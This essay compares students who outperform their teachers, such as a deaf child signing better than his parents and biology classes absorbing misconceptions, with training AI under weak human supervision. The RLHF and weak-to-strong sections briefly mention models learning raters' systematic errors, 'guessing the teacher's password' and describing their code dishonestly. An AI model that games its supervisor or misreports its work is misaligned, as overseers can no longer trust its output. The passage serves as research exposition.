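# How students come to know more than their teachers, and what this suggests for training AI on limited human supervision

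## What it means to surpass a teacher, and why AI training raises the question

A student surpasses a teacher by doing better on the same task, measured on the same scale. This is common. Chess coaches lose to their former pupils, and many doctoral students finish knowing more about their topic than their supervisors. Researchers have studied students surpassing teachers in children learning a language, school classes, apprentices, and professionals who learn from the results of their own decisions.

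All of these settings raise two questions. Where does a student who learns from a teacher get knowledge the teacher lacks? And which of the teacher's mistakes does the student learn?

The answers matter in practice to AI companies. They train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on examples and judgements from people, who cannot always check what the models produce. A model trained this way might surpass its human teachers, or it might learn their mistakes as well as their knowledge.

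### What counts as doing better

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, wrote the definition in symbols for a learner with several teachers. Let $R(f)$ be the average score that a performer $f$ earns on some test. A learner $\hat f$ surpasses the teachers $f_1, \dots, f_k$ when

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i),$$

which means that the learner outscores the best of them, and not just the average one. The result depends on the test. A pupil can surpass a teacher at mental arithmetic and still trail badly at word problems.

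In the clearest sense, a student surpasses a teacher by scoring higher on the same test, but people also use "surpass" in two other senses. One is performing more consistently. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reported that eye specialists who graded the same retinal photograph twice agreed with their own earlier grade only 70.7% of the time. A trainee who learned one specialist's rule and applied it without lapses could outscore that specialist without knowing anything the specialist didn't.

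The other is greater achievement over a career, which is usually what people mean when they say that a pupil outgrew a master. This is hard to use as evidence. Teacher and pupil worked on different problems, often decades apart and with different tools, so there is no common scale for comparing them. The pupil also had all the years after the lessons to learn from other people.

Education researchers commonly measure differences in test scores in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is a typical distance from the average score. To get an effect size, they subtract one group's mean score from another's and divide by the SD. For decades they judged the result by thresholds that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, objected that effects Cohen would call small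 are large compared with what most programmes achieve in the field. Across 747 randomized trials with standardized tests, Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD, and proposed calling anything below 0.05 small and anything from 0.20 upward large. Intensive tutoring in Chicago high schools raised mathematics scores by 0.23 SD, enough to lift a student from the 50th to the 59th percentile. By fifth grade a school year adds about 0.40 SD or less, so a difference of 0.10 SD is worth at least a quarter of a year's progress at that age.

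Many programmes achieve less than that. *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) reports that 36% of the trial effects it counted were below 0.05 SD. Effects also often look two to four times as large on tests that researchers design around their own lessons as on broad state tests. Simple correlations tend to be larger than effects from experiments.

### Random and systematic error

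A random error varies from one occasion or teacher to the next, so it can average out. A systematic error is one the teacher makes consistently, so more lessons repeat it. Language Log's *Noise and bias* quotes a shooting-range example in which a noisy team scatters its shots widely and a biased team lands them consistently off target. In teaching, the most important systematic errors are misconceptions, which are stable false beliefs about a subject rather than gaps in knowledge.

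Suppose three teachers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A student who knows nothing about the subject copies the majority answer. All three teachers are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The student is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any of the teachers. With five such teachers, the student would be right 83.7% of the time. Now suppose the three teachers share a misconception that leads them all to the same wrong answer. The student will copy that answer too. Adding more teachers with the same misconception wouldn't correct the error, and might make the student more confident in it.

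The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who have never influenced one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Teachers who learned from the same textbook, for example, may all repeat its errors.

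Averaging can also work with a single teacher, provided the student can tell which cases are alike. Guan and colleagues showed this with a small neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits. With correct labels on all the training images, it misread 1.01% of new images. The researchers then permanently replaced half the labels with random wrong digits, so the network never trained on those images with their correct labels. The error rate rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.23%.

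A network can learn the right answer from a teacher that is usually wrong if the teacher's mistakes are spread over many different answers. If a teacher mislabels 80% of the sevens and spreads the mistakes evenly over the nine other digits, each wrong digit gets about 9% of the labels, while "seven" gets 20% and remains the most common label for those images. If the teacher instead called those same mislabeled sevens "one" every time, "one" would be the most common label, and nothing in the labels would reveal the mistake. Guan and colleagues conclude that the teacher's accuracy does not limit the network "provided the teacher's errors are random".

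Zhang and colleagues got a similar effect from many teachers at once. They took a database of about a billion online chess games, discarded the games of players above a certain rating, and trained models to continue the written record of a game, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, and both played at about 1500.

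The gain depended on how the models chose their moves. Each model assigns a probability to every possible move. If it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it reproduces the mixture of players it learned from, and Zhang and colleagues proved that under their assumptions such a mixture cannot outscore its best member. If it nearly always picks the most probable move, the result is in effect a vote among the players. Weak players tend to play reasonably and then blunder, each in a different place, so the vote removes many of the blunders. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, so these models surpassed their teachers largely by being more consistent. A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues connect to a lack of variety in the games it learned from.

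### Where the extra knowledge can come from

Averaging out teachers' random errors is one of four possible ways a student can come to know more than they do. It recovers the right answer only when the teachers give that answer more often than any single wrong one.

Prior knowledge is what the learner brings to the lesson, including built-in tendencies. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper on AI training, notes that a new language is easier for someone who already speaks several than for someone who speaks only one. Prior knowledge can also help a learner correct a teacher's mistakes. A reader who knows the grammar of a language can learn from a textbook full of typos, because most of the typos produce sentences the reader can tell are ungrammatical. The network in the digit experiment also needed a little prior knowledge, because each image had only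 one label and the network could average labels only by treating similar images alike.

A student can also learn from other sources, such as books, peers and additional teachers, and can do better than take a majority vote among them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so the majority can be wrong, and describes two other ways to learn from a group. One is to pick the right specialist for each question, taking cryptography from the cryptographer and law from the lawyer. This works for a model that merely imitates text if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. The other is to combine facts. If one person knows which firm Ann works for, and another knows which city the firm is in, someone who has listened to both can work out which city Ann works in, although neither of them could.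 Abreu and colleagues tested these methods in an artificial world of fictional people and places, and argue that all of them require a sufficiently varied set of experts.

The last source is outcome feedback, which is information about whether an action or judgement was right that comes from the world rather than from a teacher's opinion. The standard example in AI is the Go program AlphaGo. It began by imitating the moves of human experts and then played against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of the digit experiment, told Fortune (2026) that AlphaGo moved far past the experts once it began to generate its own training data. Hinton expects the same in mathematics, where a system can make conjectures and test them. A human teacher's accuracy doesn't limit this kind of learning, but the learner must be able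 to observe outcomes soon enough to learn from them.

Most real students draw on several of these sources at once, which makes the human cases hard to interpret. A pupil who outscores a teacher may have averaged out the teacher's mistakes or learned from a better book.

### What a teacher can give

Teachers also differ in what they pass on. A teacher can demonstrate a task while the student watches, or give only the answer, like the solutions at the back of a textbook. A teacher can also grade what the student has done, or choose tasks, which determines what the student practises but doesn't necessarily show how to do it.

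Each of these signals requires a different ability from the teacher. Demonstrating a somersault requires being able to do one, while grading it requires only recognizing a good one. A student who learns from grades can therefore try things the teacher could never do, and will improve until the teacher can no longer tell better from worse, after which the student learns what the teacher likes. Choosing tasks requires the least skill at performing them, and the typical error is leaving out a topic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) takes the idea further for AI, with a training method in which a weaker supervisor only criticizes the work. The reasoning is that a supervisor may be able to give useful criticism without being able to solve the task or judge the work as a whole.

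The most knowledgeable teacher does not always give the most useful answers. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared 30 language models as teachers of six smaller ones. Even when all the answers were correct, the strongest teacher's were not always the best for a given student, and answers matched to the student worked better.

### How people train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers have the model predict, over and over, what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and adjust it slightly after each guess. Hinton argues in Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, that a model must make some sense of a question to predict the first word of its answer. In the terms used above, pretraining is learning from demonstrations by a vast number of writers, who make different slips but share common misconceptions.

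A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but this does not make it a helpful assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, including replies that people wrote to demonstrate good answers. They then train it on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People compare several responses to the same query and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The assistant then generates responses, and training reinforces those that the reward model scores highly, so people grade the assistant only indirectly. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn that preference too, and collecting more ratings will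 not remove it.

Developers increasingly look to the stages after pretraining to improve what models can do, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

All this works well as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person who cannot follow the code cannot reliably say whether it does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model describes it honestly. Other tasks are too broad for any single expert to verify from end to end. For these, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses a judgement that specialists can still give, that a particular answer is wrong. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient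 has. "Limited human supervision" here means training in which people can give only few, partial or fallible judgements of what the AI does. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) calls humans "weak supervisors" of systems smarter than themselves.

The comparison with teachers and students comes from people in the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, writes that people might guide superhuman systems as professors mentor students who come to surpass them. In experiments where a weaker model supplies the labels for a stronger one, Burns and colleagues call the stronger model the "student". Hinton, discussing the digit experiment in the podcast, says that smart students dismiss half of what their adviser tells them as rubbish, listen to the rest, and end up smarter than the adviser.

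These versions of the analogy differ in how the student comes to know more than the teacher. The professor's students also had libraries, colleagues and experiments of their own. Burns and colleagues expect a strong model to have learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so that the supervisor only has to draw it out. Hinton's students seem to know which half of what they are told is rubbish. The network in the experiment could not tell which labels were wrong, but it succeeded because the errors were random. It is harder to learn from an adviser who is wrong about the same thing every week. The textbook with typos comes from a forum post, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), which also draws a comparison with human students who "guess the teacher's password", that is, produce whatever the teacher will accept. According to the post, students often learn to do this, and they do not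 need to be much cleverer than the teacher to manage it.

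## A deaf child who signed better than his parents

Many deaf children learn to sign from parents who are not fluent signers. Newport (2016), in *Statistical language learning*, reports that only 5 to 10% of deaf signers are native users of American Sign Language (ASL), so a child who starts ASL at birth often learns it from people who started in their teens or later. Late learners seldom master all of a language's grammar. They sometimes use a required form and sometimes drop or replace it, and nothing in the context predicts which.

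Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, studied a deaf child they called Simon. His parents were also deaf. Both had learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15, and they were his only source of the language. When Simon was seven, they tested his ASL morphology, which is how meaningful units called morphemes combine into signs. The researchers compared his results with those of his parents and of eight children whose parents were native signers.

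The task tested verbs of motion, which combine several morphemes in a single sign. In a sign for a car driving past a tree, for example, the shape of one hand shows what kind of thing is moving, that hand's movement shows how the thing moves, and its position relative to the other hand shows where. A signer can get some of these right and others wrong, so each type of morpheme has its own score.

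*When Learners Surpass Their Models* (Mandelshtam and Komarova, 2014), a mathematical paper that borrows the earlier study's title, gives the scores by type. On motion and location, Simon's parents used the correct ASL form about 65 to 75% of the time. Simon scored about 20 percentage points higher, level with the children of native signers. Handshapes were harder for everyone in the family. For the secondary object (the tree in the example), his parents were right 43% and 37% of the time, and Simon was right 59% of the time. For the central object (the one that moves), he did no better than his parents overall.

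On most of the test, then, Simon outscored the better of his two parents.

### How a learner can boost the most common form

Simon seems to have picked the form his parents used most often and used it more often than they did. Newport and her colleagues call this frequency boosting. In frequency matching, by contrast, a learner who sees a form 70% of the time also uses it 70% of the time. Boosting works like a majority vote over everything the parents sign. Many of his parents' errors were random, so the correct form was usually still the most common one.

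Mandelshtam and Komarova showed that a very simple learning rule is enough to produce this. Suppose a rule of grammar has two forms. The learner divides $L$ points between them and uses each form with a probability equal to its share of the points. Each time the parent uses one form, the learner moves one point to that form from the other, unless that form already has all the points.

Let $\nu$ be the proportion of the time that the parent uses form 1, and let $\lambda = \nu/(1-\nu)$ be the odds of seeing form 1 rather than form 2. In the long run, the learner must go from $i$ points on form 1 to $i+1$ as often as it goes back. Each example moves it up with probability $\nu$ and down with probability $1-\nu$, so it must spend $\lambda$ times as long at $i+1$ points as at $i$. If $\nu$ is 70%, $\lambda$ is about 2.33, and the learner spends more than twice as long at each number of points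 as at the number below. With ten points, the learner spends about 57% of the time with all of them on form 1, and most of the rest with eight or nine.

Averaging over all these positions gives Mandelshtam and Komarova's formula, which can be written as

$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{L(\lambda-1)} + \frac{L+1}{L(\lambda^{L+1}-1)},$$

where $P$ is how often, on average, the learner uses form 1 after a long period of learning. With $L = 10$, a form that the parent uses 70% of the time rises to about 92.5%.

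The strength of the boost depends on $L$. A learner with a single point repeats the last form it saw, so on average it matches the parent. If the parent uses a form 70% of the time, a learner with two points uses it 75% of the time, and one with a hundred points uses it more than 99% of the time. Mandelshtam and Komarova proved that a form the parent uses more than half the time always gets a boost if $L$ is greater than one, and that its frequency approaches 100% as $L$ grows. A learner with a large $L$ learns more slowly, because each example shifts its habits by less.

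Learning is also slower when the parent is less consistent. This fits Singleton and Newport's suggestion that Simon, at seven, was still signing some handshapes like a much younger child of native signers. Some handshapes also combine several morphemes, such as one for an object's shape and another for its size, which makes errors more likely. A child who gets each of two morphemes right 80% of the time, independently, gets both right only 64% of the time.

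### When the most common form is wrong

Simon's parents usually signed "vehicle" with a handshape that is wrong in ASL. His father used it 67% of the time and his mother 47%, an average of 57%. Simon used it 73% of the time. With $L = 10$, a value chosen here for illustration and not fitted to Simon's data, the formula gives about 74%.

Simon's habit of boosting his parents' preferences corrected most of their mistakes but made this one worse. Their preference for the wrong handshape was a systematic error, so he used that handshape even more consistently than they did.

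His mistake is also evidence that he learned to sign from his parents. A child who had been picking up ASL from fluent signers would have seen the right handshape for vehicles. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) cites the error as the most compelling sign that Simon was reorganizing his parents' signing.

Simon also improved on his parents in cases where they used the correct form less than half the time. One parent signed "plane" correctly 44% of the time and the other 11%, an average of about 28%, while Simon signed it correctly 67% of the time. This was possible because there are usually several ways to get a sign wrong, so the correct form can be the most common one without being the majority. If a parent uses the correct form 40% of the time and splits the remaining 60% evenly among three errors, the correct form is still twice as common as any of them.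 If there were only one wrong form, it would be in the majority, and Simon would have favored it instead.

Mandelshtam and Komarova extended their rule to cover this. With $M$ forms, the one the parent has just used gains a point, and each of the others loses $1/(M-1)$ of a point. A form the parent uses a proportion $p$ of the time therefore gains on average if $p > (1-p)/(M-1)$, which simplifies to $p > 1/M$. With four forms, the threshold is 25%. In their simulations, the learner boosted the most common form. For "plane", at 28%, this explanation requires at least three different errors, each less common than the correct sign. The 28% figure also gives both parents equal weight, but Simon might have paid more attention to the parent who got the sign right more often.

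The calculations show that a child could do what Simon did without any built-in knowledge of grammar, but they don't show that he learned this way. Mandelshtam and Komarova say their fit to his overall scores is only roughly in the right range, and the rule doesn't explain why a child should boost while an adult does not.

### Children and adults learning invented languages

Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) taught people small artificial languages in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* to find out whether age matters and what kinds of inconsistency learners remove. In the first experiment, 40 adults watched filmed scenes of toys and objects over six sessions and heard a sentence describing each one. The grammar was regular except for the determiners, small words like "the". Depending on the group, these followed the noun 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the time, with no pattern to when they appeared.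 When the adults later made up sentences, they used determiners about as often as they had heard them.

Hudson Kam and Newport then taught a 17-word version, which they called Sillyspeak, to children of about six. Seven of the children heard determiners with 60% of the nouns in sentences. Five of those seven settled on a fixed pattern of their own, but only one of them always used determiners, while the other four never did.

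The 2009 experiments added competing determiners. The main one appeared 60% of the time, and several "noise" determiners made up the other 40%. Of the 22 children who heard an inconsistent version of the language, 19 followed a consistent pattern when they spoke, compared with only 2 of 12 adults. The children followed different patterns. Eight always used the main determiner, eight used none, and one always used a noise determiner. The other two invented rules, such as using a determiner only in sentences with an object.

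These children made the language more regular, but often not by boosting the main determiner. The teaching method may explain part of this, because the experimenters first drilled the nouns without determiners. Hudson Kam and Newport calculate that if those drills count, the children in the 60% group of the first study had heard determiners with only 35% of the nouns. By that count, leaving the determiner out was the most common pattern, so the children who dropped it may have been boosting too.

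A later experiment that Newport describes avoids the problem, because every noun in its sentences had a determiner, either *ka* (67% of the time) or *po* (33%). Adults reproduced these proportions very closely, while children used *ka* about 90% of the time. The formula with $L = 10$ also gives 90%.

Adults can regularize too, if the input is inconsistent enough. When Hudson Kam and Newport spread the inconsistency across 16 determiners, each appearing 2.5% of the time, adults used the main determiner in almost 90% of cases. The rarity of the other forms was not the cause, since adults learned the rare determiners fairly accurately when each one always went with the same nouns. Children can also learn rare forms that follow a rule, which is how English-speaking children eventually learn to say "went" instead of "goed".

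Regularizing may affect what children say more than what they know. In the 2009 study, children rated the noise determiners they had heard higher than their own speech would suggest. In *When regularization gets it wrong*, Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018) taught six-year-olds and adults two new words whose use followed a probabilistic pattern. The children oversimplified the pattern only when they spoke. Most variation in real languages does follow a pattern, so a learner who removes it makes a mistake.

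### A new sign language in Nicaragua

Simon's parents had at least learned part of an existing sign language. Until the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and no sign language to learn. They communicated with their families using gestures developed at home. An expanded special education school opened in Managua in 1977 and a vocational school in 1981, by which time more than 200 deaf students were attending. The teachers taught in Spanish, with little success. But the students began to develop a way of signing among themselves, and each new group of children learned it from the older ones.

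*Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) compared three generations of these signers, with ten people in each. The first had joined the signing community before 1984, the second between 1984 and 1993, and the third later. All had started signing by the age of six. The researchers showed them a cartoon and filmed them retelling the story. They also filmed ten hearing Nicaraguans telling it in Spanish, to study the gestures they made as they spoke.

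Senghas and colleagues studied how people described movements such as rolling down a hill. A single hand motion can show both the rolling and the descent, while English separates them into two words, "rolling" and "down". The hearing speakers never separated the two in their gestures. First-generation signers separated them in 27% of their descriptions, second-generation signers in 78% and third-generation signers in 73%.

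Splitting up the movement loses some information, because "roll" followed by "descend" could mean that something rolled and then went down. Some signers repeated the first sign, as in "roll descend roll", to show that the two happened at once. But signers can also recombine separate signs to describe events they have never seen.

The first generation still signed in the older way as adults, despite years of contact with younger signers. Senghas and colleagues conclude that the children who arrived in the mid-1980s could reorganize the language in ways that the first generation, by then adolescents, could not.

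Frequency boosting does not explain this change. The first generation showed both parts of the movement together in 73% of its descriptions, and learners who boosted the most common form would have combined them even more often. The second generation instead made the less common method the normal one. These children must have preferred it for some other reason, perhaps because signs with a single meaning are easier to learn or to combine.

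It is also harder to say that these children surpassed the signers they learned from. Simon's signing could be scored against that of native ASL users, but Nicaraguan Sign Language had no established standard. Its younger signers had a more systematic language, but it is less clear that separating the parts of a movement is itself an improvement. Many established sign languages often express those parts in a single movement, and Nicaraguan signers may eventually do the same.

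### Innate grammar or general learning

Linguists have long disagreed about where this extra regularity comes from. Derek Bickerton argued in the 1980s that children have innate knowledge of how languages work and use it when the language around them is incomplete. His main evidence came from creoles, full languages that develop where people without a common language have to communicate. On this view, Simon expected grammar to follow rules and so found rules in his parents' erratic signing.

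The alternative is that children regularize because of how they learn in general. In an old type of experiment, people guess which of two lights will flash next. If one light flashes 70% of the time, in random order, adults usually guess it about 70% of the time. This makes them right on 58% of trials (0.7² + 0.3²), while always guessing the more common light would make them right on 70%. Young children are more likely than adults to stick with the more common light. Explaining that doesn't require a theory of grammar, and Hudson Kam and Newport think that much of the regularizing in their experiments has the same origin.

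They suggest that children may have trouble retrieving the rarer forms from memory and so use the common one instead. This would also explain why adults began to regularize when they faced 16 noise determiners. But *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, a review of this research, cites other work in which memory limits did not necessarily lead to more regularizing, and casts doubt on them as the main cause.

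General learning of this simple kind also leaves some findings unexplained. *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development* reports an experiment with an artificial language that always put adjectives on one side of the noun and numerals on the other. Most real languages put both on the same side, as English does in "two red cups". Adults reproduced the unusual order perfectly, but children often moved both onto the same side, a pattern their teacher had never used. They were as likely to choose the side that English doesn't use, so they were not just copying English. The examples they learned from were completely consistent, so there was no variation to boost and no error to average out.

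That result favours some built-in preference, but the preference need not be knowledge of grammar. A child might simply find it easier to learn one rule for where nouns go than two. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues that such general preferences can have effects that look specific to language. Newport similarly argues that children learn from the statistics of what they hear or see, with biases that weaken with age. Hudson Kam and Newport said in 2005 that their data could not decide between language-specific and general mechanisms. Later experiments have narrowed the dispute but not settled it.

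The answer matters less for Simon than it might seem. An innate expectation that grammar is regular could have led him to settle on one handshape for vehicles, but he couldn't have worked out which one ASL uses from that expectation, because the choice is a convention. He had to learn it from his parents, who had it wrong.

### How far one case goes

Simon was only one child, and another child with the same parents might have done worse. Newport and a colleague also followed his signing over time and, according to Hudson Kam and Newport, confirmed that he was making his parents' inconsistent signing more regular. They found a similar result in three other deaf children, who learned ASL from hearing parents who had learned it late.

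Hudson Kam and Newport also describe immigrants' children in Stockholm who learned Swedish mainly from adults who had learned it late. The children spoke a more consistent version of the adults' Swedish, which still differed from standard Swedish. Some of them also learned standard Swedish at school.

Parents' skill can still matter, despite Simon's success. Later research looked at 44 deaf children, aged eight months to five years, whose hearing parents were learning ASL. The parents took a 30-question comprehension test and marked which of 534 signs their child could produce. Among children of about two and a half and older, those whose parents signed better knew more signs, even after the researchers allowed for the child's age and the age at which the child first saw ASL. At about a year and a half, the parents' skill made no clear difference.

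This is a correlation, and the child's signing may partly explain the parents', since a child who signs a lot gives parents a reason to learn. Good ASL classes might also help both parent and child. The parents didn't need to be close to fluent. The best of them signed about as well as students in their third or fourth semester of ASL, and most of their children had normal vocabularies for their age. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* cites research in which deaf children with hearing parents had vocabularies as large as those of a comparison group if the children began ASL by six months of age.

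The vocabulary results are compatible with Simon's because the two studies measured different things. Simon's parents used most of the forms he needed at least some of the time, and he used them better than they did. But parents can't teach a sign they never use. In the formula, a form with $\nu = 0$ stays at zero whatever the value of $L$, so the child has to learn it from someone else.

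## Biology classes in Oklahoma: how teachers pass on misconceptions

Simon must have learned his wrong handshape for vehicles from his parents, because they were his only source of ASL. In schools it is much harder to tell where a mistake came from, because students arrive with misconceptions and their teachers often hold the same ones. If teacher and student both misunderstand natural selection at the end of a course, the student may have learned the misconception in class or had it all along.

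In *Teachers teaching misconceptions*, Yates and Marek (2014) tried to separate the two. They surveyed 35 biology teachers in Oklahoma public high schools and 536 of their students on 23 statements about evolution. One statement was that "survival of the fittest" basically means that only the strong survive. (To a biologist, the fittest are those that leave the most surviving offspring, strong or not.) People could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, or choose "undecided/never heard of it". The teachers took the survey before the school year, and the students took it in the first week and again after their lessons on evolution.

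Students held an average of 8.98 misconceptions before the lessons and 9.46 afterwards. The number rose for 259 students, fell for 216 and stayed the same for 61. Yet students rated their knowledge of evolution higher than before, and they chose "undecided" for an average of 2.15 statements, down from 3.92. Yates and Marek concluded that the average student finished the course more confident but less competent.

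### How students can gain correct and false beliefs together

The students did become more confident, but "less competent" doesn't follow. A student who is undecided about a statement has neither a correct belief nor a misconception about it, so correct beliefs and misconceptions can both increase as students make up their minds. The number of correct answers, calculated by subtraction from the averages Yates and Marek give, also rose.

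| Average answers per student | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9.96 | 11.27 |
| Misconception | 8.98 | 9.46 |
| Undecided | 3.92 | 2.15 |

Correct answers rose by 1.3 per student and misconceptions by 0.5. When students took a side, they were right 52.6% of the time before the lessons and 54.4% afterwards.

One statement was that the second law of thermodynamics prevents complex life from evolving from simpler life. This is a misconception, because under that law order can increase in a system that takes in energy, as the Earth does from the sun. The share of students who were undecided fell from 44.8% before the lessons to 26.3% afterwards. The share who agreed rose from 20.5% to 28.5%, and the share who disagreed rose from 34.0% to 44.6%.

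Misconceptions can increase even when nobody has taught anything false. Suppose a student is undecided about four statements before a course and learns nothing from it, but feels obliged to have an opinion afterwards, so flips a coin for each. On average, this adds two correct answers and two misconceptions. The student would seem to have gone backwards if we counted only the misconceptions, or to have learned something if we counted only the correct answers.

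Yates and Marek also calculated an overall score that avoids this problem. They gave each answer one to five points, with three for "undecided", so the coin flips would not change the student's expected score. The average score rose from 70.11 to 71.72 out of 115, a gain of about 0.23 SD, while the number of misconceptions rose by about 0.17 SD.

According to Yates and Marek, slightly more than half of the students who had been undecided moved to the correct view. If half of the 1.77 answers that stopped being "undecided" had become misconceptions, the average number of misconceptions would have risen by almost 0.9. It rose by only 0.48, so students must also have given up some of their original misconceptions.

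### Whether the misconceptions came from the teachers

For each statement, Yates and Marek compared students whose teacher held the misconception with students whose teacher held the correct view. If teachers pass on their misconceptions, the first group should move towards the misconception more than the second. This happened on ten statements, the opposite happened on another ten, and there was no difference on two. The last statement could not be compared because no teacher held the misconception.

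Only two of the differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time, and they were in opposite directions. When teachers denied that there is a large amount of evidence for evolution, the share of their students who also denied it rose by 22 percentage points, while it fell by one point among other students. But when teachers believed that a scientific theory is a "best guess" or "hunch", the share of their students who believed this fell by 19 points, compared with one point among other students. In 22 comparisons, about one should pass the 5% test by chance.

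The result about evidence is harder to dismiss as luck, since chance alone would produce a result that strong only about once in 10,000 times. But that probability was calculated as if the more than 500 students were independent. The comparison is really between the classes of 12 teachers and those of 22, and students in the same class share a town, a textbook and one another's company. The result is still plausible, because a teenager has little way of judging how much evidence there is for evolution, and a teacher who doubts evolution can convey that doubt just by leaving the evidence out. Yates and Marek cite an earlier survey in which about a quarter of Oklahoma's life-science teachers put moderate or strong emphasis on creationism.

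Many of the other misconceptions clearly had a different source. Before the lessons, 63% of students thought that "survival of the fittest" means that only the strong survive, and afterwards 69% did, compared with 40% of the teachers. Even among students whose teachers rejected this idea, acceptance rose by five percentage points. Perhaps the lessons made the phrase familiar without making its meaning clear. In two classes, the students' average score was higher than their teacher's even before the lessons.

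The study also had no control group of similar students who took the survey twice without the lessons. Students could have changed their minds because of another course, a film or a conversation at home. One teacher spent no time on evolution, and that teacher's 17 students lost an average of one misconception each, but one class is not enough to support a conclusion. The teachers were volunteers from only 32 of the state's 474 public high schools. They may have been more comfortable with evolution than their colleagues, in which case other classes could have done worse.

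*Student Acquisition of Biological Evolution-Related Misconceptions*, a dissertation that used the same survey with 76 teachers and 993 students, also found more misconceptions after the course than before, but only one of the 23 misconceptions was significantly more common. Together, the two studies give good evidence that a biology course can leave many misconceptions in place, and much weaker evidence that students learn them from their teachers.

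### Knowing the answer and knowing the popular mistake

A teacher can understand a subject without knowing how students misunderstand it. In *Understanding Misconceptions*, Sadler and Sonnert (2016) describe a study they published with colleagues in 2013 that measured both kinds of knowledge. They gave 20 multiple-choice questions on physics and chemistry to 9,556 American middle-school students at the beginning, middle and end of a school year. The students' 181 teachers answered the same questions and, for each one, marked the wrong answer they thought students would choose most often.

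The wrong answers show whether students have a misconception or don't know the answer. Students who don't know tend to spread their guesses over several options, while a shared misconception leads them to the same one. When a question asked what happens to the wax of a burning candle, only 17% of students correctly said that it turns into invisible gases, while 59% said that it all melts and drips to the bottom of the holder. On 12 of the 20 questions, at least half of the students who answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer.

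Teachers answered 82.5% of the twelve misconception questions correctly but predicted the most popular wrong answer only 42.7% of the time. On the other eight questions, students gained 0.77 SD over the year if their teacher knew the answer and 0.31 SD if not. On the misconception questions, students gained 0.40 SD if their teacher knew only the right answer, barely more than the 0.37 SD they gained if their teacher got the question wrong. They gained 0.56 SD if their teacher knew both the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The advantage was specific to the topic, so a teacher who understood electrical circuits and the usual mistakes about them was not noticeably better at teaching chemical reactions.

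Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge*, used the same method with 79 biology teachers, 2,749 high-school students and 29 questions. They measured the strength of each question's misconception by the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular one. On questions with weak misconceptions, students whose teacher knew the right answer did equally well whether or not the teacher could also predict the popular mistake. On questions with the strongest misconceptions, students whose teacher knew both the right answer and the popular mistake were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students whose teacher knew only the right answer, and about 20 points more likely than students whose teacher got the question wrong.

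A teacher who expects a particular mistake can raise it in class and give students a reason to abandon it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the popular wrong answer may then become the easiest one to rule out. Ruling out one of five options raises the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%, even for a student who still doesn't understand the topic, so part of the advantage may be test-taking skill.

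Neither research team observed the lessons or assigned teachers to students at random, so teachers who know the common mistakes may also be better teachers in other ways. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a randomised trial in British classrooms in which students who made a mistake received either a written hint about that mistake or a live chat with a tutor. Of the students who received the hint, 86.8% resolved the misconception, compared with 94.9% of those who chatted with a human tutor. Both groups got help aimed at their own mistake, so the trial can't show how students would have done with a teacher who didn't know what the mistake was.

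Many teachers don't recognise students' common misconceptions. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Biology teachers often fail to recognise misconceptions* reports on a survey of 182 practising and trainee biology teachers in Germany, who read students' statements about evolution. Participants who had never taught the topic identified about half of the misconceptions, and experienced teachers identified about 60%. Fewer than half of the participants would have responded in a way the researchers considered constructive. In an American study that Chen and colleagues cite, an extra year of teaching improved teachers' knowledge of misconceptions by less than 0.01 standard deviations on average.

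### What students learn when the teacher is wrong

When the physics and chemistry teachers got a misconception question wrong, most of them chose the wrong answer that was most popular with students, so their mistakes were systematic.

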